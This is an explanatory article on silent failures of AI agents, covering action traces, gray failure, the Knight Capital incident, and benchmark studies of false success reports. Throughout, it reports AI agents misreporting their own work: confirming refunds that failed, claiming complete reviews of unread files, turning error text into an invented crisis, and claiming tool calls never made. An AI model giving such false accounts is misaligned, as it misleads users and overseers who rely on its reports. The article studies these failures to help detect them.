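# Inspecting AI agents' action traces and preventing silent failure

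## What is an action trace, and when is a failure silent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to serve customers, write code, search documents and change records in databases. An agent acts on other systems, and its closing message about what it did there can be wrong, whereas the mistakes of a chatbot that only answers questions are visible in its answers. People who run agents therefore keep a record of each action, read it to find out where the work went wrong, and build checks and limits around the agent so that failures show up early and do little damage.

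The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary code around it that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and can block or record them. To call a tool, the model writes a function's name and arguments in an agreed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final message. The code that recognises tool calls can have bugs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, describe an early version of their code that could parse only one of two formats and recorded every tool call as a response to the user.

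A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final message. An action trace is the ordered record of a run. It contains the inputs, the messages, the tool calls with their arguments, the results and the timings. Many papers call it a "trajectory". Agents need such a record more than most software does, because the model decides at each step what to do next, and nobody can work out from the program's code what the agent did in a past run. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* that an agent can handle the same request differently the second time, even with the same model and the same instructions.

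A trace consists of spans. A span is the record of one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and usually includes a status that marks it as fine or as an error. Spans can be nested, so the agent's handling of a request is a parent span, and the model and tool calls it triggers are its child spans. Tracing comes from web services, where a single request passes through many programs and engineers want to follow it from end to end. Pathak and colleagues collected their traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing.

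### An airline refund, line by line

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that reports a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database has no record of one. The paper doesn't include the agent's trace, so the one below is invented, except for the false report and the $686.

1. 14:02:07, customer message: a request to move booking K7Q2 to a cheaper flight on 18 May and refund the difference.
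2. 14:02:09, model call: the output is a request to run `get_booking`.
3. 14:02:10, tool call `get_booking(K7Q2)`: status ok; two passengers, $1,412 paid by card.
4. 14:02:13, tool call `search_flights(18 May)`: status ok; two seats for $726 in total.
5. 14:02:16, tool call `change_booking(K7Q2, 18 May, refund 686)`: status error; "refund not authorised, no changes saved".
6. 14:02:19, final message to the customer: the new flight is confirmed and $686 is on its way back to the card.
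7. 14:02:19, end of run: status completed, no exception.

The list leaves out the model calls between lines 3 and 6, which would look like line 2. The calls in lines 3 and 4 only read information. The call in line 5 is a write call, which is supposed to change something, and it failed. The error text went back into the model's input, and the model produced a confirmation anyway.

The run could also have gone wrong without line 5. Suppose the agent looks up the booking, finds the cheaper flight and goes straight to the confirmation without making the write call. No span would have an error status, so a reader of the trace would have to notice that the call is missing, which is harder than noticing a red line.

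Line 7 doesn't help in either version, because it records only that the harness's loop ended normally. Even a status that the agent fills in itself can be uninformative. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks on simulated email, payment and shopping apps, the agent can finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database field. Advani counted what four agent designs wrote there. One wrote "success" 1,503 times and another wrote it 1,099 times, and neither ever wrote "fail", even when the task had failed.

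The trace also lacks the state of the booking after the run. To learn that, somebody has to query the airline's database.

### Five ways a run can end

The same request can end in five ways that are worth keeping apart.

| Ending | Booking afterwards | What reaches the customer |
|---|---|---|
| True success | New flight, $686 back on the card | A confirmation |
| Crash | Old flight, or a half-finished change | An error page, or nothing |
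| Refusal | Old flight | A message that the agent will not make the change, for instance because the fare rules forbid it |
| Honest failure | Old flight | A message that the change did not go through, or a transfer to a member of staff |
| False success | Old flight | A confirmation |

The customer receives the same thing in the first and last rows. Advani defines false success as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment, meaning the databases and other systems that the agent acts on, so the conversation alone can never establish it. False success accounts for close to half of the failed runs in Advani's airline and retail tests.

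The categories in the table's middle rows are less distinct than the table suggests. Advani sorted failed customer-service runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a run as a false success, while "I cannot", a transfer to a person or "shall I proceed" marked it as an honest failure. Runs that matched both lists, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. This rule counts refusals as honest failures, which is reasonable for a study of misleading reports because neither a refusal nor an admitted failure misleads the customer.

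A refusal may also be the correct outcome. Much of the research in this area uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, or its successor τ²-bench. Both grade a run by the final state of the environment. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to that state, and Naagarajan and Streif note that a successful run on these tasks can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. Two runs with the same last message can therefore belong in different rows.

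Even a true success can be doubtful, as when an agent refunds the right amount to the right card without first making an identity check that the airline's policy requires. A check of the database would pass this run. Advani sets such runs aside as "corrupt success", Cao and colleagues' term for runs that reach the correct end state by breaking the procedure.

### Silent to whom?

A failure is silent when no usable signal of it reaches anyone who could act on it. Published definitions tend to mention the signal but not the person who could act on it. Naagarajan and Streif call a run a silent failure when the agent misses the task's goal but produces no error or crash. Pathak and colleagues write of failures that occur without clear error signals. Yet both papers include runs whose traces contain errors.

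Naagarajan and Streif give the example of a retail agent that tried to exchange an order under the number #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up. The environment returned an "order not found" error, and the agent gave up soon afterwards. Tool errors were common in the researchers' first batch of runs, with rates of 0.44 on airline tasks and 0.72 on retail tasks across 654 tool results. They reserve the term "truly silent" for failed runs without any tool error, which they analyse separately.

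Pathak and colleagues built a similar mixture into their labels. They traced a stock-market assistant made of several agents and marked a run as anomalous if it strayed from the path an expert had defined, called any agent or tool more than once, or had an error status in one of its spans. Of the 2,921 anomalous runs, 1,245 had a recorded error, which a one-line search of the traces could have found. The other two criteria can flag runs that succeeded. For example, an agent that uses the same tool to look up two share prices is marked as anomalous, but it may still give a good answer. High detection scores on this data show that a program can recognise unusual runs, but they are weaker evidence that it can recognise runs that fail the user.

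Whether a failure is silent depends on who could have noticed it. In the airline run, the harness received the error in line 5, passed it to the model and wrote it to a log. The customer saw a confirmation, and an engineer watching for exceptions and slow responses saw a healthy service. If nobody reads the log and no program searches it, the failure stays silent until the customer checks a card statement. If the airline ran a nightly job comparing the refunds its agents had announced with the refunds its bank had paid, the agent could still send the same false message, but the failure would no longer be silent to the airline.

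The two 2026 papers classify hand-offs differently. Naagarajan and Streif describe a four-step airline run in which the agent looks up the customer and then transfers the case to a human without making the required change. They count this as a silent failure because the trace contains no error and the text is courteous and fluent. Under Advani's rule, it would be an honest failure. It seems more useful to check whether the transfer reaches anyone. The signal has arrived if a member of staff picks up the case with the request attached, but not if the transfer leads to an unattended queue. The simulated airline has no staff, so the benchmark cannot show whether the signal arrived.

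The same paper also distinguishes omissions from harmful actions by whether the goal can still be reached. If an agent stops before issuing the $686, someone else can still issue it. A harmful action makes the goal unreachable, as when an agent cancels a ticket that the airline cannot reinstate. Both kinds of failure can end with a friendly message and no error.

Software can also read traces. A monitor usually gives each run a score for how suspicious it looks, and researchers evaluate those scores using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

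### Fail-fast, fail-safe and fail-silent

Engineers worried about unnoticed failures long before language models existed. Work on agents often uses three of their terms, the third of which is easy to misread.

A fail-fast component stops at the first fault it detects. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, which discusses Tandem Computers' fault-tolerant machines, Gray (1985) asked that each software process either work correctly or detect the fault, signal the failure and stop. To do this, the process routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs. A payment process built this way would halt and raise an alarm on receiving a negative amount, where a more forgiving one might post it. Because some faults leave a module unable to signal, Gray has each module send an "I AM ALIVE" message at intervals or keep resetting a watchdog timer, which raises an alarm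 if it isn't reset in time. A fail-fast harness would have ended the airline run at line 5 with a crash instead of a false success. The argument for preferring the crash depends on it being visible.

A fail-safe system ends in a harmless state when it fails. For example, a spring may push a gas valve shut when the power goes out. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor if the harm it does is about as large as the benefit of correct service. This definition doesn't require the system to stop, which would be harmless for the valve but not for the flight computer of an aircraft in the air.

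A fail-silent component stops producing output when it fails. *TTP* (Kopetz and Grünsteidl, 1994) describes a network for car electronics in which separate computers, called nodes, exchange messages and control parts such as the engine and the transmission. Each node delivers either a correct result or no result. To do this, a node has to detect its own internal faults and switch off before it sends a wrong message. All the nodes share a timetable, so a receiver can detect a missing message as soon as its due time has passed, without needing an error message.

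This kind of silence reduces the hardware needed to survive failures. *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems* (Powell, 1991) states that K+1 copies of a program, run on separate nodes, can survive K node failures if the nodes are fail-silent, but 3K+1 copies are needed if a failed node may do anything at all. Surviving two failures therefore takes three copies in the first case and seven in the second. With fail-silent nodes, one surviving copy is enough because any answer that arrives is correct. If failed copies can send different wrong answers to different receivers, the healthy copies must outnumber them by more than two to one before the receivers can agree on the correct answer.

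Being fail-silent is therefore desirable, because other parts are waiting to notice the silence. The agent in the airline run did nearly the opposite and kept producing output after the fault, and that output was wrong. The older vocabulary adds to the confusion, because Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all. They would often classify what papers on agents now call a silent failure as an unsignaled content failure, in which the output has the wrong content and comes with no warning. In a false success, the system also signals that all is well. A timetable like the one in the car would not catch this, because the confirmation arrives on time and in good order. Catching it requires checking the confirmation's content against the booking and the card.

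## How do failures in automated systems go unnoticed?

In the airline run, the harness received the error, but the customer never learned of it. Engineers who investigate unnoticed failures often similarly find that some part of the system had the information but didn't pass it on, or that the information changed along the way. Such failures are much older than language models, and operators of large cloud services have a name for a common kind.

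### Gray failure

A gray failure is a fault too subtle to detect quickly and with certainty, such as a network link that loses a few packets. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) describe several from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and report that in their experience such faults are behind most cloud incidents. Fault-tolerant software usually assumes that a component either works or has stopped. A component with a gray failure is still running, so the software leaves it in place.

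A system has a gray failure when it appears unhealthy to at least one app but healthy to the observer. An app is any program or person that uses the system. The observer is the part of the system that gathers information about its health so that another part can start repairs.

| | App finds the system healthy | App finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Observer finds it healthy | No failure, or a fault still too small to matter | Gray failure |
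| Observer finds it unhealthy | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, such as a crash; repairs begin |

In one of the Azure cases, some virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, had severe network trouble, for instance because of a driver bug. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, short "still running" messages like the ones Gray recommended. Each heartbeat travelled over a local connection to a helper program on the same physical computer, and that program passed it on. The heartbeats never used the broken network path, so the machines looked healthy and nothing repaired them until a customer complained.

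Redundant components can make a gray failure worse. When a network switch crashes, the others take over its traffic, but a switch that drops packets at random usually stays in use. Suppose a request splits into m parts and each part passes through one of n switches at random. The chance that a particular switch handles at least one part is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 16 switches and 100 parts, that is 99.8%. Nearly every request then passes through every switch, so one bad switch delays nearly all of them, and adding switches raises the chance that at least one is bad.

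Automatic repair can also spread the damage. In another Azure case, a storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned work to servers. The program kept sending data to the server until the server crashed. Rebooting didn't fix the shortage, so the server crashed again. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service, its load moved to the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

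The airline agent's false success doesn't fit the table very well. The customer is in the app's position and has a friendly confirmation, while the observer sees a run with the status "completed". Both find the system healthy, which the table counts as no failure. The case becomes a gray failure only when the customer reads the card statement. Huang and colleagues could assume that whoever was on the receiving end would notice a fault, but with a language model between the system and the customer, the customer may notice nothing for weeks.

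### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on market access.

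The trouble started in a program that split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg without it.

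In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old on-off setting to activate it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it, so it kept sending small orders for every customer order. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which led to 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were already complete, but it could not pass this on to the program sending the small orders.

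Knight had received warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, an internal system responded to some early orders by sending a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. The wording can't have helped either, since anyone who remembered Power Peg knew it was supposed to be disabled.

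After the market opened, senior staff at Knight could see an unusually large position growing in one account, but they couldn't tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders.

Then the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the next orders activated it there too. The staff had apparently blamed the most recent change, which is usually a sensible guess, but they could not see that the faulty server was the one without it.

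The SEC believed that a simple double-check of the installation, or a procedure that fed the e-mails into Knight's monitoring, could have prevented the loss. It also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it. That control seems the most useful of the three measures, because it would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg or the eighth server.

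### Watching a machine that usually works

Knight's monitoring tool depended on somebody watching it closely, which people are not very good at when they have other work to do. Psychologists call this problem automation complacency, in which a person supervising an automatic system stops checking it properly and misses its failures.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of the effects of such complacency. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges. The program detected most malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to detect the ones it missed.

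*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes this set-up in more detail, in a study of 24 adults. In every ten-minute block, the pointers on four gauges drifted away from the centre 16 times in total. When the program detected a drift, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key.

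For half of the participants, the program caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did about equally well. In every later block, the group with the changeable program caught significantly more of the malfunctions the program had missed. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The 1993 paper puts the start of the difference at about 20 minutes. When the researchers switched the program off completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

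Within the constant group, people whose program caught only 9 malfunctions in every block, missing almost half, were about as inattentive as people whose program caught 14. The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference. A steady pattern seems to have been enough for people to stop looking.

Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected malfunctions very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. So participants missed the faults because they were busy, not because the faults were hard to see. Somebody who skims an agent's reports between other jobs is in a similar position, and a run status of "completed" is much like the green light. The comparison is imperfect because a wrong sentence in a report is harder to spot than a pointer in the wrong place, and the gauges went wrong far more often than most production systems do.

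### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

A language model can rewrite a warning, which didn't happen at Azure, where the detectors monitored the wrong place, or at Knight, where staff didn't read their e-mails. The most detailed record of such rewriting comes from Wei Wu, an independent researcher who runs a personal-assistant system built around language models. In June 2026, Wu published a study of the system's silent failures, covering 22 incidents in eight weeks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) summarizes that study and tests an automatic detector on the incidents.

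The system had been running since March 2026. It had about 40 scheduled jobs for tasks such as collecting material, passing it to language models and sending the user a digest. The user could also chat with an agent. Wu had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system follows its own rules. Both kept passing during most of the incidents.

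Wu sorts the incidents into five classes by mechanism.

**Environment quirks** are unexpected differences in how a platform or operating system behaves. One of them stopped a watchdog, a program that raises an alarm when other programs fail. Nothing was monitoring the watchdog, so it stayed down for seven days.

**Wrong design assumptions** cause failures when a situation arises that the code's author didn't expect. One program read a model's answers by position, treating a particular line as the title and the next as the text below it. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later line moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator string as the title.

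**Swallowed or diluted errors** are reported but disappear or lose their meaning on the way. An evening digest failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because other jobs had used up a backup model provider's free quota during the day. The provider's response explained this, but the error passed through three programs that each removed part of the explanation, and the alert that reached the human was useless. The checks themselves also had this kind of fault. The code for 67 of them was in a field that the checking program didn't read, so it ran empty code 67 times and recorded 67 passes.

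**Fabrication** occurs when the system turns a fault into believable content.

**Operational omission** means that the code is right but somebody forgot a step. Wu also puts faulty diagnostic tools in this class, which is the largest, with eight incidents. In one, a new daily analysis was written, tested and installed, but nobody added it to the schedule that starts the jobs. It never ran, so it produced no log in which someone could have found an error. Knight's eighth server would also belong in this class.

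### The invented platform crisis

Wu calls the fabrication class "fail-plausible", meaning a failure that a language model turns into fluent, believable and false output. In the clearest example, a single bad character led to a report on a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although there was no crisis in the system's source material.

1. Every night, a job looked for connections among about 290 notes. It sent the notes to a language model in separate requests and saved the answers. A final request then asked a model to find common themes in them.
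2. Some text from the web contained a Unicode surrogate, which is half of a two-part character code and is invalid on its own. The program that wrote the request stopped with an error when it reached this character, and left the request unfinished.
3. The program that passes requests to the model providers received this fragment and rejected it with an error code of 400, which means a malformed request.
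4. The job logged the error. Programs normally have one output channel for results and another for diagnostic messages, and the logging function used the one for results.
5. The next part of the job collected everything on the results channel and saved it as the model's answers. The saved answers now included lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The final request gave these lines to a language model as material to analyse. The model produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
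7. The system sent the analysis to the user as an ordinary digest.

Up to step 5, this is an ordinary software bug, and a crash or a digest full of error codes would have been easy to notice, but step 6 removed the evidence. Wu thinks a model given a lot of error messages is most likely to build a story about trouble on a platform. This explanation sounds right, though Wu didn't test it, for instance by giving the model the same lines again and comparing the results.

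Wu also writes that every component in this chain behaved as designed, but the logging function used the wrong channel. A small code change sent its messages to the diagnostic channel instead, which alone would have broken the chain. Wu added other protections, including one that cleans up invalid characters.

Something similar happened in the chat, where the system saved an automatic alert in the conversation history as if it were a normal message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the agent replied that it had received a follow-up task about the alert. It told the user to give a background program Full Disk Access, a macOS permission.

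Even a simple script can fabricate output. When a language model call failed in a weekly review job, a script sent leftover headings as though they were the review. The script still recorded in the job's status file that a language model had written the text, because it always recorded that. The result looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

### Sixty days of empty output

The longest recorded silent failure in this system was a backup to an external drive that failed for 60 days. The system had an error message, EPERM, which shows that the operating system refused permission but not why.

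Over several weeks, Wu and an AI assistant used the data to rule out six explanations for the failing backups, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection. They found and repaired a problem with file ownership, but the backups kept failing.

The operating system's log contained the explanation. On macOS, programs started by the standard scheduler, including the backup, don't have Full Disk Access unless someone grants it. The advice the agent invented in the chat was therefore roughly right, by coincidence. Wu still counts it as a fabrication because nothing in the agent's input supported it.

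The investigation took so long partly because macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which list things such as open files and access rights. Without permission, the tools returned nothing, and the program that collected their results recorded this as "normal/empty". Each check therefore seemed to show that everything was fine. Wu later changed the tools to log a refusal separately from an empty result.

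Someone reading an action trace may not be able to tell why a search tool returned an empty list. The customer may have no bookings, or the agent may not have permission to see them.

### How long it took, and who noticed

The silent failures Wu describes lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour case started when an agent finished a task and saved a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which was a reserved name. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model answered with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, and the message delivery program deleted this code. For 13 hours, the user wrote to the agent and received no reply.

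There was at least one shorter incident, a nine-hour outage of the delivery program itself. The program had three alarms. A filter for quiet hours muted one, another wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone, and the third, a restart script, reported success without checking whether the program was working again.

Bugs in the code itself tended to be found quickly, because the next run or test exposed them. The failures that went unnoticed for a long time came from permissions, installation and monitoring, where Wu had no tests. The code's complexity made little difference to how quickly failures were noticed. This is a pattern in 22 incidents and not a statistical result, but Knight's loss fits it, because the new code worked and the mistake was in copying it.

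People found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output as a user would. They noticed, for example, that a digest "looked shallow" or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. The unit tests found almost none, partly because a fault that a test catches is by definition not a silent failure.

Having a person or program read the output more carefully would help less than it seems. In the follow-up study, Wu examined 24 incidents, the original 22 and two later ones, and found that a program reading the system's output could not have detected 16 of them, because there was no faulty text to read. People discovered about 15 of the original 22 incidents (70%), so many of those discoveries must have concerned something other than faulty text. Often the person probably noticed that a message was missing because, like the receivers in Kopetz and Grünsteidl's car network, they knew when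 one was due.

Wu's detector, which reads content, recognised none of the four new kinds of failure in its test. The detector itself also failed silently ten times during development.

Users are often the first to notice failures at much larger organisations too. Anthropic writes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that users began reporting worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025, and that it opened an investigation late that month.

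### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu found that nearly every incident had three layers of causes. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from seeing it. In the platform crisis, the bad character was the trigger and the error messages on the results channel were the amplifier. In the backup failure, the blocked diagnostic tools were a concealer.

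Separating triggers from amplifiers and concealers helps in choosing the right repair. Removing one trigger, such as a bad character, achieves little because there will always be another. Amplifiers and concealers are part of the system, and its owner can find and fix them. Wu reports that whenever a failure recurred, the earlier repair had dealt only with the trigger. In one case, Wu added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight others.

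Knight's loss fits the same categories, although the SEC doesn't use these terms. The missed server was the trigger, the missing counter was the amplifier, and the unread e-mails were a concealer. The SEC's criticism of the firm also resembles Wu's argument. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had accidentally continued to use test data after an exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

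The three layers are easier to identify after a failure than before it. The people who assigned them already knew the outcome of each case, and another investigator might classify the missing counter as the trigger.

### How far the record can be trusted

Wu's figures come from one system on one operating system over eight weeks. Its two operators, Wu and Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents themselves, and no independent annotators checked their classifications. Wu thinks reasonable people could disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent. The 70% figure may also be unusually high because Wu paid more attention to the output than most operators would.

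The record includes only failures that someone eventually found, so it omits any that were still silent at the end of the eight weeks. Those could have lasted longer than 60 days.

Claude helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the manuscript. This is a concern because the study examines how such AI systems tend to turn fragments into a good story, and some of its causal chains are suspiciously neat. Wu discloses Claude's role and has published the incident reports and code, so others can check them. The individual mechanisms are believable because they are specific and mostly familiar to engineers, but the percentages are much weaker evidence about agents in general.

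### Silent failures in other agents

In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied public bug reports from two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI) and two toolkits for building agents (LangChain and CrewAI). They looked for bugs that appear only when a model behaves in a particular way and the harness handles that behavior badly. After filtering, they read 3,037 reports and found 255 such bugs.

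Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 bugs. In these, the agent seems to work normally but gives a wrong result without warning the user. Crashes came next with 71. The proportions varied widely between products. Silent errors made up 56 of the 82 bugs in Codex but only 5 of the 47 in LangChain, where most of the bugs were crashes. Somebody noticed and reported all of these bugs, so the true share of silent errors could be higher.

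In one of the Codex reports, the harness had shortened a long conversation to save space, and the summary left out the files the agent had already edited. The agent made a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user. In another, the agent said it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and checked the network traffic. The harness had no record of these tool calls, and the user had never given the agent permission to make them. Neither problem was visible from the final message alone.

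Tests can also miss failures if they check the wrong thing. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on security-related programming tasks. The researchers confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the usual tests of whether code works missed security problems. That is a high rate, about one trace in six, but the tasks were chosen for their security risks.

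An agent reads a tool's result before any person or monitor does, so it could be the first to notice a problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how often agents notice by introducing faults into tools. When a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials. When a tool returned a wrong but plausible value, they treated it as a problem in only 58.8% of 374 trials (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 71.2%). In 39% of the wrong-value trials, the agent accepted the value and carried on, sometimes finding a way to reconcile it with what it had learned earlier in the conversation.

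## When an agent reports success, how often is it wrong, and can a monitor tell?

An agent that accepts a wrong value from a tool usually still reports success. Measuring how often such reports are false requires comparing them with the state of the environment, as Advani did for 9,876 runs on τ²-bench.

### False reports on τ²-bench

Advani took the runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which acted as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents completed 8,146 tasks and failed 1,730. Of the failures, 616 were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous, judging by the wording of the last message.

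| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

If every successful run ended with a confirmation to the customer, 616 of 8,762 confirmations, or 7%, were false. The share was 11% for the airline and 12% for the shop. The real shares are probably a little higher, because some successful runs end with a transfer to a person instead of a confirmation, and some of the ambiguous failures may also have misled the customer.

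The labels depend on a list of phrases, a crude method. A human reader who checked 200 labelled failures agreed with the list on 91.5% of them, but the check left out the ambiguous failures. Counting all of those as false successes would raise the false-success share of failures from 36% to 56%.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer there can check the state of the system independently and can tell the agent if the problem isn't solved. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain and it contains just 15 false successes. The telecom tasks also differ from the others in many ways.

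### Comparing models

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's, with the other six models in between. These figures don't show which models mislead people most often, because each is a share of that model's own failures. For example, an agent that fails 5 tasks in 100 and falsely reports success on 4 has a share of 80%, while one that fails 40 in 100 and falsely reports success on 10 has a share of only 25% but misleads more than twice as many customers.

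Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview writes out its reasoning before it answers. When it falsely reported success, this reasoning averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. Advani read some of it and found explanations of why the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Advani's AppWorld results are mainly of historical interest, because the agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. Their advantage is that the labels come from the agent's status field rather than its wording. Advani excluded the two agent designs that never wrote "fail" and any runs that ended without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The share was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, and was 70% on the hardest.

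This is again a share of failures. The two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of those claims were false. That is ten times the τ²-bench figure, but the models were older and the tasks were different.

### Newer models on long reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It tested twelve models, including several from mid-2026, on five tasks in which the agent had to read a set of files and report on them. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service, checking a collection of mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. All the files in a task fitted into the model's input at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

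A program searched each trace for lines of text that occurred in only one of the files. If even one of a file's unique lines had reached the agent, the program counted that file as touched. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in the other 152 it admitted that it had missed files. The researchers call both the false claims and the omissions "misleading", and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Only 366 runs touched every file, so even if the agent claimed a complete review in all of them, that claim was false more often than it was true.

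The results for six of the models, each with 100 runs, look like this:

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

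Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims, but it left more files unread than most models did and usually didn't report them. A monitor that checked only for false statements would rate it as the most honest model in the table.

The false claims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and runs with a false claim missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their readers at least knew the review was incomplete.

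In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the agent to hand parts of the work to subagents, which are agents that it starts and directs. More runs then touched every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates shouldn't be read as typical of agents in general. The test has only five tasks, which the researchers made long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also did much of the design work by trying versions on Claude Opus. The test does show that current models can give a false account of their own work without any broken tool or pressure to lie.

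### False reports that users noticed

Nobody has a reliable count of all the false reports agents make outside benchmarks, but there are records of users objecting to them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find places where a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass removed cases that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

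The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, for instance by giving a false status. This is a share of episodes, not of sessions, because one session can contain several episodes and many contain none. The overall rate of episodes fell over time, but the share involving false reports grew.

Tang and colleagues could count only false reports that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat. Their method missed cases where the developer believed the report or fixed the code without comment. The study therefore gives good evidence that false reports happen in ordinary work, but little about how many go unchallenged.

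### Why LLM judges miss false successes

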